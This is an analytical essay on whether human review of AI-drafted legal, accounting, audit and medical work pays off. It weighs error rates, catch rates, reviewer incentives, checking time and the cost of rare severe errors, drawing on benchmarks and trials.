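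Researchers have rarely tested this with AI errors. The heart-sound experiment varied the AI's error rate, but only from 10% upwards. In Lijo's experiment, the drafts contained no errors at the 2% setting and one at 5%, too few to show whether the reviewer became less attentive. If lawyers' catch rates fell in the same proportion as in Fleck and Mitroff's test without corrections, c in the memo example would fall from 70% to about 54%, and the break-even error rate would rise from 1.2% to 1.6%. Deliberate cuts in checking time can have a much larger effect.

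### Why rewarding accuracy becomes expensive

So far we have assumed that the lawyer cares about the firm's losses as if they were personal. Suppose instead that the lawyer in Lijo's example bears only a tenth of the loss from an escaped error. The lawyer's own threshold is then ten times higher, at 8.5%. If e is 5%, the firm would like the lawyer to check for about 9 minutes, but the lawyer would rather not check at all.

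A firm can try to close this gap with a bonus, but in 2025 the Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon showed that the necessary bonus grows as the AI improves. They called this the human–AI contracting paradox. The firm can see whether a memo turned out to be right but can't see how carefully the lawyer read it. A lawyer who approves everything unread still earns the bonus whenever the AI was right. Reading carefully raises the chance of a correct memo only by e·c, so the bonus motivates a lawyer only if

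bonus × e·c ≥ the lawyer's cost of careful reading

In the memo example, suppose careful reading costs the lawyer $50 in effort and catches 70% of errors. Suppose also that the lawyer never overrides a correct memo, and that the firm eventually learns which memos were wrong.

| AI error rate (e) | Smallest bonus per correct memo | Average bonus paid per memo | Losses prevented per memo |
|---|---|---|---|
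| 10% | $714 | $693 | $1,400 |
| 1% | $7,143 | $7,121 | $140 |
| 0.1% | $71,429 | $71,407 | $14 |

The firm pays the bonus on nearly every memo, mostly for memos the AI would have gotten right anyway. If the firm could see the effort and pay $50 for it, careful reading would be worth paying for until e fell to about 0.4%. With a bonus for accuracy, it stops being worth paying for once e falls to about 7%. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) describes the same effect in finance, where better AI makes investments succeed more often even when the worker shirks, so it costs more to motivate the worker not to shirk.

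More complicated bonuses don't remove the problem. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that if pay is proportional to the number of correct outputs, the necessary pay grows at least as fast as 1/e as the error rate e falls. Random spot checks don't help, because a firm that checks one memo in ten has to pay ten times the bonus on each memo it checks. The paper also covers every other rule that bases pay only on which outputs turned out right, including prizes for perfect batches and for agreeing with a second reviewer. The necessary pay might grow more slowly under some of these rules, but under all of them it grows without limit as e approaches zero.

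The proof assumes that pay can't be negative. If it can, a penalty gives the same incentive at a much lower cost. At e = 1%, a fine of $7,143 for each escaped error would motivate the lawyer as well as the bonus, and a careful lawyer would pay an average of only $21 per memo. That average stays the same as the AI improves, but the fine has to grow tenfold whenever e falls tenfold, and eventually no lawyer could pay it or would accept the job. The $2,500 fine in the Delaware case would motivate $50 of effort only while e is above about 2.9%, even if every escaped error led to a fine. Lawyers also have reputations and licences to protect, so their real incentive is stronger than the fine alone.

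A summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative lists three ways a rational firm might respond to the paradox: limit or delay its use of advanced AI, rely on the AI entirely and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The third response could make sense in the memo example, where the more accurate AI leaves the firm worse off. Excluding repair costs, the firm loses about $1,288 per memo to escaped errors and bonuses when e is 11%. At 7%, the bonus is so expensive that the firm does better without review, and it loses $1,400 per memo to escaped errors.

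The setback ends once e falls below about 6.4%. The firm is then better off with no review than it was with review when e was 11%, and it continues to gain as the AI improves. The paradox is a more lasting problem where an escaped error is so costly that a firm can't accept even a rare one.

### Paying for the checking itself

A firm can avoid the growing bonus if it can observe the checking. It could use the software's logs to pay lawyers for each cited decision they open. Because this payment doesn't depend on how often the AI is wrong, the cost stays close to $50 per memo.

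A log records only that the lawyer opened a decision. A lawyer can scroll through it without thinking, and paying by the click would encourage that. Experiments on rare targets suggest that even honest compliance may not be enough. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews several attempts to make people search more thoroughly. Showing people which parts of a picture they had not yet looked at did not make their searches more complete. Forcing them to wait before answering did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect, which is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. Filming them improved detection overall but did not eliminate the effect either.

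Logs are more useful for checks with a definite answer, such as whether a quotation appears in a decision. The firm can ask the lawyer to record the page number, which is hard to do without finding the quotation.

### Planting known errors

Yin and colleagues propose that firms deliberately insert known errors and pay reviewers a bonus for each one they correct. Suppose the firm plants an error in 5% of memos. Careful reading then raises the lawyer's chance of a bonus by 5% × 70%, or 3.5 percentage points, whatever the AI's error rate. A bonus of about $1,429 per planted error corrected is enough to motivate careful reading, and it costs the firm an average of $50 per memo. If the AI's error rate is 1%, rewarding accuracy would cost $7,121 per memo.

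The firm can alter a correct memo or reuse a mistake the AI made in the past. Altered memos are easy to produce, but reviewers might learn to recognise them. Reused mistakes are real, so reviewers can identify them only by checking the work. However, old mistakes may no longer resemble new ones once the AI has improved.

Airports already do something similar with software that projects images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage and tells screeners when they have found one. In the United States, a screener whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training. The fake weapons are mainly for training and monitoring, but they might also help screeners stay attentive when real weapons are rare.

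Becker and colleagues tested this in a simple search for one letter among others. The target appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary displays. Adding 50 displays with feedback, many or all of them containing a target, helped people find more of the targets in the ordinary displays without increasing false alarms. In an eye-tracking experiment, the share of these targets found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

The improvement did not carry over to other kinds of target. When people searched for both a T and an O, and every planted target was a T, they became no better at finding the O. Eye tracking may explain this, as it showed that people inspected about as many items as before but looked first at those resembling the target that the researchers planted most often. If a firm planted only invented citations, its reviewers might therefore get better at catching those but no better at catching misdescribed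 decisions. Yin and colleagues assume that a bonus raises effort in general, so their theory doesn't allow for this.

Other findings also limit what a firm can expect:

- Planting may have to be frequent. With 50 planted targets in 300 displays, targets appeared 25% of the time instead of 10%, and a further experiment suggested that this higher frequency, more than the feedback, produced the benefit.
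- *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and those also raised false alarms.
- *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not detect more cancers than having two people screen each image.
- *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, but that how often a target appeared influenced them more than the reward did.

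A bonus for catching planted errors also gives lawyers no reason to leave correct memos alone, so f could rise. To limit this, the firm could include some memos it knows to be correct and withhold part of the bonus from lawyers who spoil them. It must also make sure that planted errors the lawyers miss never reach a client.

Even a perfect scheme for keeping lawyers alert can only get them to read carefully, which costs $50 per memo. If e is 0.1%, that reading prevents $14 in losses, so the firm would spend more on careful reading than it saves.

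### An AI that fails in predictable places

The Wharton summary recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, since reviewers can then concentrate on the weak areas. Suppose the AI gets 20 of 1,000 memos wrong. If those errors could be anywhere, e is 2% for every memo, and an accuracy bonus that motivates lawyers to read them all costs about $3.55 million. If all 20 are among 100 memos on foreign law, e is 20% for those and zero for the rest, so the firm can pay the bonus on the 100 alone, for about $34,000. In both cases the lawyers catch 14 errors and save $280,000.

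A firm could reasonably choose an AI whose errors are concentrated in a few areas over one that makes somewhat fewer errors but scatters them. But the firm needs to know where the weak areas are, and that knowledge goes out of date whenever the developer changes the model. Reviewers who expect trouble only in foreign law will probably miss an error anywhere else. Developers also have good reason to fix the weaknesses that customers can describe, which leaves the ones that nobody predicted.

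## Whether checking AI-drafted legal and financial work costs less than doing it

The net value of review is how much better it is to check a memo than to send it unread. But a lawyer who isn't allowed to send a memo unread must choose between checking the AI's draft and writing the memo from scratch. AI drafting then saves time only if checking and repairing a draft takes less time than writing one. Based on the best general figures, it seems to save a modest amount of time. The saving is probably largest where a reviewer can compare the draft with a source, and it can disappear where the only way to check a conclusion is to work it out again.

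### The time to draft, check and redo

Let D be the time a professional takes to do a task by hand, m the time the AI takes to draft it, and r the average time to repair a draft that is wrong. If the reviewer finds every error, the average time per task with AI is

m + k + e·r

and using AI saves time if this is less than D.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional work, estimated how long work takes to do and to check, using 220 tasks from 44 occupations. The experts who supplied the tasks took 404 minutes on average to do one, and other experts took 109 minutes to assess a finished piece of work. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, took about 4.5 minutes to draft each task, about 90 times faster than the experts. Graders who compared unlabeled versions from GPT-5 and the experts preferred GPT-5's 39% of the time.

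The calculation treats that 39% as the share of drafts an expert would accept. It assumes that the expert does the whole task by hand whenever a draft falls short, so e is 61% and r is equal to D. The average time with AI is then

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

The 90-fold speed advantage shrinks to 404/360, or 1.12-fold, and the cost falls by a factor of 1.18. An older model, GPT-4o, drafted 327 times faster than the experts, but graders preferred its work only 12.5% of the time, so using it would have taken longer than working by hand. With GPT-5's drafting time, AI saves time only if experts accept more than (m + k)/D, or 28%, of drafts.

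The next table keeps GPT-5's drafting time and varies the share of drafts that experts accept.

| Drafts accepted | Drafting and checking | Redoing rejected drafts | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 113.5 minutes | 246 minutes | 360 minutes | 1.1 times |
| 80% | 113.5 minutes | 81 minutes | 194 minutes | 2.1 times |
| 95% | 113.5 minutes | 20 minutes | 134 minutes | 3.0 times |
| 100% | 113.5 minutes | None | 113.5 minutes | 3.6 times |

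As the AI improves, review time increasingly limits the speed-up. Raising the AI's success rate from 39% to 80% saves 166 minutes per task, but raising it from 95% to 100% saves only 20. Even an AI that drafted instantly and never erred could make this process at most 3.7 times faster, because the task takes 404 minutes by hand and review alone takes 109. Halving the review time at a 95% success rate would do more, making the process about 5 times faster.

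### Why the true saving could be larger or smaller

Experts would rarely redo a whole task because of one mistake. Lijo calculates that if failed drafts took no time to repair, GPT-5's speed-up would be 3.56 times, so the true figure lies somewhere between 1.12 and 3.56. Some drafts that lost the comparison were also good enough to use. GDPval's calculation omits the time a supervisor would spend reviewing the expert's own work, so it understates how long the work takes by hand.

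Other assumptions overstate the AI's speed-up. The calculation assumes perfect review, whereas doctors in the studies described earlier caught 20% to 65% of AI errors. It also multiplies the average rejection rate by the average task time, which underestimates the time spent redoing rejected drafts. Models did best on tasks that take an expert less than two hours, so the rejected drafts tend to be the ones that take longest to redo. Suppose one task takes 100 minutes and another takes 700, and the AI succeeds only on the short one. The calculation gives 200 minutes of redoing per task, but the true average is 350. GPT-5's real speed-up under GDPval's own rules was therefore probably below 1.12.

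The 109 minutes could overstate or understate how long a review takes. Patwardhan and colleagues timed graders comparing pieces of work, so the figure includes reading the expert's version as well as the AI's. But graders don't have to sign the work or answer to a client for it, so they might check it less carefully than someone who does.

*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) reports times for experts who did the same 220 tasks with Claude's help, including time spent writing prompts, waiting, checking and correcting. With occupations weighted by their share of the economy, these experts took about 23% less time than unaided experts, a speed-up of 1.3. Their work also seems to have been better, since an AI system working alone matched it only about half as often as it matched the unaided experts' work. However, different people did the aided and unaided work, which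 may explain part of the difference. The aided experts could also draft jointly with Claude, which may be faster or slower than checking a finished draft.

### The price at which the saving disappears

If some errors get past the reviewer, a firm has to weigh them against the time it saved. Lijo proposes dividing one by the other to get a *break-even defect cost*:

break-even defect cost = time saved per task / extra escaped errors per task

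If AI saves 18 minutes per task but leaves three more errors per 100 tasks than people working by hand, using it is worthwhile only if each additional error takes less than 600 minutes (18/0.03), or ten hours, to fix. Each firm can compare that threshold with its own estimate of the damage an error causes.

By GDPval's figures, GPT-5 saves 44 minutes per task. If imperfect review let through five more errors per 100 tasks, the saving would disappear once each escaped error cost more than about $4,400, or about 15 hours of work at the memo example's rate of $300 an hour. At that example's much higher figure of $20,000 per escaped error, one extra escaped error in about every 90 tasks would cancel the saving.

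Lijo also applies the measure to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and co-authors, who gave business consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants working alone took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. GPT-4 therefore saved 11.5 minutes but lowered accuracy by 24.5 percentage points, so the break-even time for fixing an error is 11.5/0.245, or 47 minutes. A wrong recommendation to a client would usually take far longer to undo.

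### The verification-value paradox

In law, the usual objection is that checking takes back whatever time the drafting saved. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, gives the fullest version of it. The argument has five steps:

- AI models reproduce patterns in text and have no built-in connection to the facts, so any output may be false.
- Users can't see how a model reached its answer, so they can't rule out an error by following its reasoning.
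- Lawyers owe duties of honesty to courts and clients, so they must check everything the AI produces.
- The net value of AI is the efficiency gain minus the cost of verification.
- As AI saves more work, more depends on its output, so the cost of verification rises along with the gain.

Yuvaraj concludes that the net value of AI to lawyers will often be negligible. Yuvaraj's shorter commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), calls the fifth step a hypothesis and cites a study in which AI tools built for law firms gave false information 17% to 33% of the time.

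The first three steps give good reasons to check AI output, but none of them bears on how long the checking takes. The fourth restates the comparison between D and m + k + e·r. So the conclusion depends on the fifth step, which is doubtful. Higher stakes do justify more checking, but in the search model from the previous section, making an escaped error ten times as costly adds only about 11.5 minutes to the best checking time, which is little compared with several hours of drafting. If the duty is to check every citation, the checking time depends on the number of citations, not on how long the memo would have taken to write.

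Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* illustrates the paradox with research that would take a lawyer 10 hours. The AI returns an answer with 25 citations, and the lawyer has to confirm that each case exists and supports the point. The article suggests this could easily take eight hours or more, which is at least 19 minutes per case. At five minutes per case, it would take about two hours. Both per-case times are guesses. But the 10 hours of research by hand would also include reading the cases.

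The paradox is more convincing for omissions. Checking all 25 cases does not reveal a twenty-sixth that would decide the matter the other way. To be confident that nothing is missing, the lawyer has to repeat the search, which may have taken most of the original 10 hours.

### What practitioners reply

A practitioner's critique, Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, points out that Yuvaraj has no measurements of how long verification takes. It also argues that checking has always been part of a lawyer's job. Partners already read junior lawyers' memos and check expert reports, so only the additional checking should count as a cost of AI. This correction is fair, and it applies to GDPval's sum too. The critique also claims that editing a mediocre draft is much faster than writing a good one, but it gives no timings either.

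It also argues that lawyers who use a general chatbot for research are using the wrong tool, and that studies of older systems reveal little about the error rates of newer ones that search legal databases and validate citations. A British lawyer with more than 30 years in practice replied in the comments that such tools still make things up, that it can take a long time to establish that a case doesn't exist, and that lawyers must also look for what the AI left out. Software that looks up citations in bulk now saves much of the time needed to identify nonexistent cases, but it doesn't detect omissions.

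Recent benchmarks give very different error rates for legal work. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) reports that the leading model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks in a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey in October 2026. In November, the best score on the legal part of APEX-Agents was about 77%. If lawyers redid every failed task, and drafting and checking took the same share of their time as in GDPval, AI would make the work slightly slower at the Harvey rate and about twice as fast at the APEX-Agents rate. Lawyers would often repair a failed draft instead, so both speed estimates are probably too low.

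Some published speed-ups leave out the time spent checking. *Parthenon Law* (2026) estimates that its AI system handles Harvey's matters about 70 times faster than a lawyer. The lawyer's 12.6 hours per matter and the AI's ten minutes are both estimates based on how complex the matters are; nobody logged how long the system took. If checking took 27% as long as the lawyer's work, as in GDPval, the speed-up would fall to about 3.5 times even if every draft were right.

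Firms' accounts don't yet show a large saving. Zhang and colleagues report that billable hours at the largest US law firms were nearly flat in 2025 while revenue grew 13%. Growing demand for legal work could have hidden some time savings.

### Timed trials in law

The best trial comparing checking work with doing it comes from a court. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, an uncontested ruling. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County review as many as 30,000 such requests a year to see whether the creditor's papers meet the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an AI tool that assesses whether each requirement is met and quotes the passages that support its assessment.

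Sixty-six law students received 80 minutes of training and were randomly assigned to work with or without the AI tool. Each student then reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. The files averaged about 55 pages. Students without the tool had to find the evidence themselves, while those with it could start from the passages the AI had found.

| Requirement | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | AI alone | Time saved |
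|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 88% | 87% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% | 31% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% | 30% |
| Request matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% | 24% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% | 18% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% | 7% |

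Overall, students with the tool were 25.9% faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate, so they did not trade accuracy for speed. The savings of 24% to 34% are statistically significant, but the last two could be due to chance. Worledge and colleagues note that the requirements with the largest savings made students search many pages for a particular fact. Proof of agreement is usually in one known place, so the AI saved students little searching. The chain of ownership takes extra reasoning even after the reader has found the documents.

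In the same study, the AI alone was right about 92.7% of the time, averaged over the seven requirements, and students using it were right about 93.7% of the time. The students caught most of the AI's mistakes, so c was above 50%, but to end up only one point ahead they must also have overruled about 3% to 7% of its correct answers. That is lower than the 10% to 20% typical of the earlier studies, in which reviewers had no source to consult. Students took about 37 seconds per requirement, or about an hour for each error they removed, net of those they added. The hour estimate is very uncertain because the one-point gain could be due to chance.

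Court staff might benefit differently, mainly through better accuracy. They know the work better than the students did but have only about four minutes per case. The students took nearly six minutes without the tool and a little over four with it. An audit of 188 default judgments that the court had granted found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% were for too much money, and 32% needed amended papers before judgment. This supports another point in the Slaw critique, that people make mistakes too, so lawyers' own work is a less reliable standard than Yuvaraj's argument suggests.

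Worledge and colleagues also describe three earlier trials of AI in legal work. In one, 59 law students drafted documents much faster with GPT-4, with little or no change in quality. In another, 206 students read legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their time by 30% without a measurable loss of quality, but AI summaries saved no time, possibly because a careful reader still has to compare a summary with the whole document, while a highlight leads the reader to the original words. The third trial found substantial time savings for qualified lawyers, but it included only four and did not measure the change in their accuracy.

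### Accounting and audit

Finance has good measurements of AI error rates but few of how long checking takes. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 bookkeeping tasks at ten simulated companies, each at month-end. Accountants wrote the tasks and an average of 14 pass-or-fail criteria for each. In July the best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria, and Mercor's later ranking lists 61.8% for accounting.

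Models did much worse on whole tasks. Even with eight attempts at each task, no model got more than 21.5% of them fully correct, so e was at least 78.5% per task. If an accountant spent the same share of time on checking as in GDPval and redid every failed task, using the AI would take longer than doing the books by hand.

An accountant would normally keep the parts that were right. If repairing a wrong draft took half as long as doing the task, the work would go about 1.5 times faster even with an e of 78.5%. Whether repairs are that quick probably depends on the task. In data entry, one wrong invoice usually leaves the others intact. In a schedule of accrued expenses, a mistake near the start can carry through every later balance, and the accountant may have to rebuild the schedule. Claude Fable 5 also scored lowest on schedules and accruals, meeting 51.0% of criteria, compared with 58.6%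 for data entry and 59.4% for reconciling accounts. Most of the failures Benchek and colleagues examined in the three best models were reasoning errors, which may be harder to locate than a missing file.

Audit results are better. In *FinancialAuditBench*, Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 45 workpapers, the spreadsheets in which auditors record what they examined and concluded, for simulated companies with an average of 179 files each. The best model passed 69% of workpapers on a single attempt. If review takes the same fraction of working time as in GDPval, and every failure is redone in full, the work would be about 1.7 times faster. But a pass covers only about ten selected checks, and the workpaper may contain other errors, so the true error rate e is probably above 31%.

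The same model passed 44% of the workpapers on all eight attempts. If every attempt at every workpaper had an independent 69% chance of passing, only about 5% would have passed all eight, so the failures must cluster on particular workpapers. This clustering matters for a second calculation in GDPval, in which an expert who rejects a draft asks for another and checks that too. The calculation gives GPT-5 a speed-up of 1.39, but it assumes that each new draft is as likely to succeed as the first. In audit work, a second attempt at a failed workpaper would be more likely than average to fail. But a firm that knew which workpapers the AI handles well could give it only those.

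Benchek and colleagues cite a Stanford survey in which 277 accountants reported that AI improved the quality of their work. A survey is weaker evidence of whether AI saves time, because people can misjudge how it affects their speed. Lijo notes that experienced software developers in a timed trial misjudged this effect by about 40 percentage points.

### Figures with a source and figures without one

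An equity research note contains facts that a reviewer can look up, such as last quarter's revenue, which is in the company's filing. It also contains judgements, such as a forecast of revenue in five years. No document can confirm that forecast, and an expert who disagrees with it can't prove it wrong today.

Lijo gives a hypothetical example of the first kind, a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings. Writing it by hand takes an analyst 90 minutes. Using an AI draft and checking it fully against the filings takes 34 minutes, including fixing two wrong figures. Giving the draft only a quick read takes 6 minutes but misses both errors. Replacing the full check with a quick read saves 28 minutes, which is worthwhile only if each wrong figure takes less than 14 minutes to sort out later.

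A reviewer has to check that each figure is for the right period and company, as well as that the digits match. In Lijo's experiment with an AI reviewer, some of the planted errors were real figures from the wrong period or from another company. When Lijo limited how many lines the reviewer could look up, it caught 89% of the figures from another company, which appeared twice in the brief, but only 44% to 67% of each of the other kinds of error.

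For simple figures, the AI may already be accurate enough that checking its work isn't worth the cost. Apart from the errors that Lijo planted, the drafting model made no mistakes in 140 briefs, which puts its error rate below about 2.1% with 95% confidence. At the costs Lijo assumed, a full check is worthwhile only if the error rate is above 4.5%. In a separate comparison, a stronger model checked every line of 20 briefs drafted by a cheaper model and corrected nothing. Using both models cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model write the briefs alone. These were short briefs on three standard figures, so the result may not extend to footnotes or to numbers that companies define in their own ways.

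Valuations are harder to check. A common shortcut is to value a business at next year's cash flow divided by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate. With $100 million of cash flow, a 9% discount rate and 3% growth, the business is worth about $1.67 billion. With 4% growth it is worth $2 billion, or 20% more. A reviewer can check the division in seconds, and perhaps the basis for the cash flow in a few minutes. But to choose between 3% and 4% growth, the reviewer needs a view of the company's market and competitors, and forming that view is most of the analyst's job.

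*Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) gives field evidence that AI can increase this burden. After FactSet, a financial data service, added generative AI, equity analysts' forecasts became less accurate on average relative to a benchmark. The decline was mostly among analysts who had more information to process. Their reports also contained more conflicting signals. A statistical model that used the same signals showed no similar decline, which suggests that the information had not got worse and that the analysts lacked the time or attention to verify and combine it. The AI supplied information for the forecasts but did not draft them, so the study doesn't measure the cost of checking a draft, though it suggests that faster production can leave people with more to check than they can manage.

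### Checking costs by task, and the minimum that duties set

The table summarises what the evidence suggests for each kind of work. Only the first row is based on a randomised trial that timed the checking.

| Task | What a proper check involves | Cost compared with doing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Finding facts in a case file | Opening the quoted passage | About a quarter to a third less time |
| Copying figures from filings | Looking up each figure, its period and its definition | Probably much lower |
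| Supporting a legal point with cases | Reading each cited case | Probably lower, since the search is already done |
| Preparing an accrual schedule | Following each balance through to the end | Close to redoing it if an early figure is wrong |
| Confirming that research is complete | Searching again | About the same |
| Choosing assumptions for a valuation | Forming an independent view | About the same |

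Most documents involve several of these tasks. A partner with a deadline memo could check its citations quickly and spend the time saved on a fresh search for cases the memo missed. If the partner accepts the AI's search as complete, the review is quick but covers only the errors that are easy to find.

Professional duties set a minimum for k. In the memo example, a lawyer takes four hours to write a memo, at $1,200, and half an hour to check the AI's version, at $150. If the AI errs only once in 1,000 memos, each review has a net value of −$156. A firm that looked only at its own costs would stop reviewing, but a lawyer who must answer for every statement in a court filing can't. Even with the unprofitable review, the firm spends about $1,000 less per memo than if the lawyer wrote it. Yuvaraj is right that duty rules out the cheapest option, but AI drafting loses its value only when the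 required check takes nearly as long as the writing.

Such a duty can also make economic sense. A firm's estimate of L may include its refunds, fines and lost clients but not the time that opponents and judges spend on a false authority. Including that time would lower the break-even error rate, and some reviews that lose the firm money would be worthwhile for the legal system as a whole.

Courts have enforced the duty, and ignorance of the technology is becoming a weaker excuse. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) recounts that lawyers in the early sanctions cases often said they didn't know AI could invent material, or had taken it for a curated legal database. It argues that such falsehoods are a foreseeable risk, which changes how to judge the lawyer's responsibility. Yuvaraj reports that one British judge has raised the possibility of criminal liability, and that the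 consultancy Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a report with alleged AI errors.

The minimum differs between professions. A lawyer has to vouch for every authority in a filing. Huang and colleagues describe reviewers in audit firms as using judgement about what to examine rather than repeating every procedure. An audit firm whose reviewers choose well can therefore lower k as its AI improves in a way that a litigator can't.

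Clients can set stricter limits than the courts do. Some forbid their law firms to use AI on particular matters, or require the firm to ask before giving confidential information to an AI. Zhang and colleagues model a client who expects a fixed benefit from AI but a loss that grows with the value of the matter, and who therefore forbids AI above a certain value. On those matters the lawyer has no AI draft to check and does the work by hand, whatever the AI's error rate.

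## How costly rare errors change the calculation

A client that forbids AI on its most valuable matters is considering both the likelihood and the cost of an error. The examples so far have mostly kept the average loss per error, L, fixed while the error rate e fell. But if an AI improves mainly by making fewer low-cost errors, L rises, and review can be worth almost as much as before.

Suppose an AI gets 5% of a firm's memos wrong. Most of these errors cost $500 each, but one memo in 2,000 (0.05%) contains an error that costs $2 million, such as a missed deadline on a large claim. The expected loss per unread memo is

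0.05% × $2,000,000 + 4.95% × $500 = about $1,025

A new model then cuts the error rate to 1%, but makes errors that cost $2 million as often as the old one. The number of errors falls by 80%, while the expected loss falls by only 2%, to about $1,005 per memo. A lawyer who catches half of the severe errors still prevents an average of $500 in losses per memo. After paying $150 for the lawyer's time and allowing about $20 for false overrides, the firm gains about $330 per review.

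The average loss per error has meanwhile risen from about $20,500 to $100,500. A firm that kept using the old average would estimate that each review prevents only about $100 in losses, and would wrongly stop reviewing.

To allow for unequal losses, the net value formula needs a separate term for each kind of error:

Net value of review = (e₁·c₁·L₁ + e₂·c₂·L₂ + …) − (1 − e)·f·H − k

If the reviewer's time and false overrides cost about the same as before, review loses value only when the expected loss it prevents (the sum in brackets) falls. That loss can also fall much faster than the number of errors. The last row of the table shows a model that still gets 4% of memos wrong but makes a severe error only once in 100,000.

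| AI error rate | Severe errors | Expected loss per memo | Loss prevented by catching half of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05% | $1,025 | $512 |
| 1% | 0.05% | $1,005 | $502 |
| 4% | 0.001% | $40 | $20 |

With the model in the last row, a $150 review loses money even though the lawyer would find plenty to correct.

The calculation also needs separate catch rates for cheap and severe errors. If lawyers caught 70% of cheap errors but only 10% of severe ones, they would catch 69% of all errors at the 5% error rate but would prevent only about $117 in losses per memo. At the 1% error rate, they would have to catch about 17% of the severe errors for review to break even.

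Firms will struggle to measure how often severe errors occur. If lawyers catch half of them, review is worthwhile as long as more than about one memo in 5,900 contains a severe error. To be 95% confident that the rate was lower than that, a firm would have to examine about 17,600 memos and find no severe errors.

### Evidence on how severe AI errors are

For GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 test of professional work, Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to rate the GPT-5 outputs that had lost to a human expert's version. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were catastrophic, a category for harmful or dangerously wrong work such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In about 23% of cases, the new rater thought GPT-5's version was better. The remaining ratings, roughly 48%, were for work that was usable but weaker than the expert's.

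If 61% of GPT-5's outputs were failures, as the earlier time calculation assumed, about 18% of outputs were unfit for use and just under 2% were catastrophic. If a catastrophic failure costs 100 times as much as a bad one, catastrophic failures account for over 90% of the combined loss. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of time and money saved leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so these rates are out of date.

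In *First, do NOHARM* (2025, revised 2026), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues tested 20 language models and four medical AI tools on 100 cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Physicians rated the harm from each possible action or omission, and an error counted as severe only if all three raters agreed. Following the AI's advice risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system.

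More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which reviewers find hard to notice. Omissions made up a smaller share of severe errors among the better models, so as AI improves, a larger share of severe errors may be visible in the text. The benchmark weights mild, moderate and severe harms at 1, 8 and 24. Wu and colleagues chose those weights to keep the ranking of models stable, so a hospital shouldn't use them as estimates of L.

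Fox and colleagues graded 617 findings of error in notes written by AI scribes, and 476 of them (77%) could plausibly have affected treatment or safety. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. But Fox and colleagues filtered out minor errors before grading, so 77% is too high for scribe errors in general. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* cites error rates of up to 15–20% in reports by busy radiologists, with only 3–5% of those errors posing a tangible risk, which amounts to at most about 1% of reports.

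Some AI systems may already resemble the last row of the table. In *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, physicians judged AI-simplified reports potentially misleading in 21 of 200 evaluations but identified no major clinical errors. Even if each evaluation covered a different report, finding none in 200 is consistent with a major error in up to 1.5% of reports. That is 30 times the severe-error rate in the memo example, so the result doesn't show that review is unnecessary.

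In law, *Parthenon Law* sorts its system's errors by cause, such as missing facts, wrong numbers or dates, and misused legal rules. The cause is a poor guide to how much harm an error does, since a wrong date might be harmless or might lead to a missed deadline. The harm also depends on how the document is used, and *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that the acceptable rate of invented citations differs between an exploratory memo and a filed brief.

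### When one model repeats an error across many cases

Suppose 1,000 lawyers handle one case each, each with an independent 1% chance of making a mistake. They will make about 10 mistakes, and almost never more than 20. Now suppose they all rely on a model that has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that causes a mistake in every case. The expected number of mistakes is again 10, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000.

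If every mistake causes the same loss, the two arrangements have the same expected loss. The shared flaw is worse if losses grow faster than the number of mistakes, as when a court can cope with ten botched cases but not a thousand. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) models this for farms that use the same software, assuming that the cost of too much or too little fertiliser rises with the square of the total imbalance. If the loss from legal mistakes rose with the square of their number, the expected loss from the shared flaw would be about 90 times that from the scattered mistakes.

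Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a thousand losses at once from one upstream failure (Tom's Hardware, *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*).

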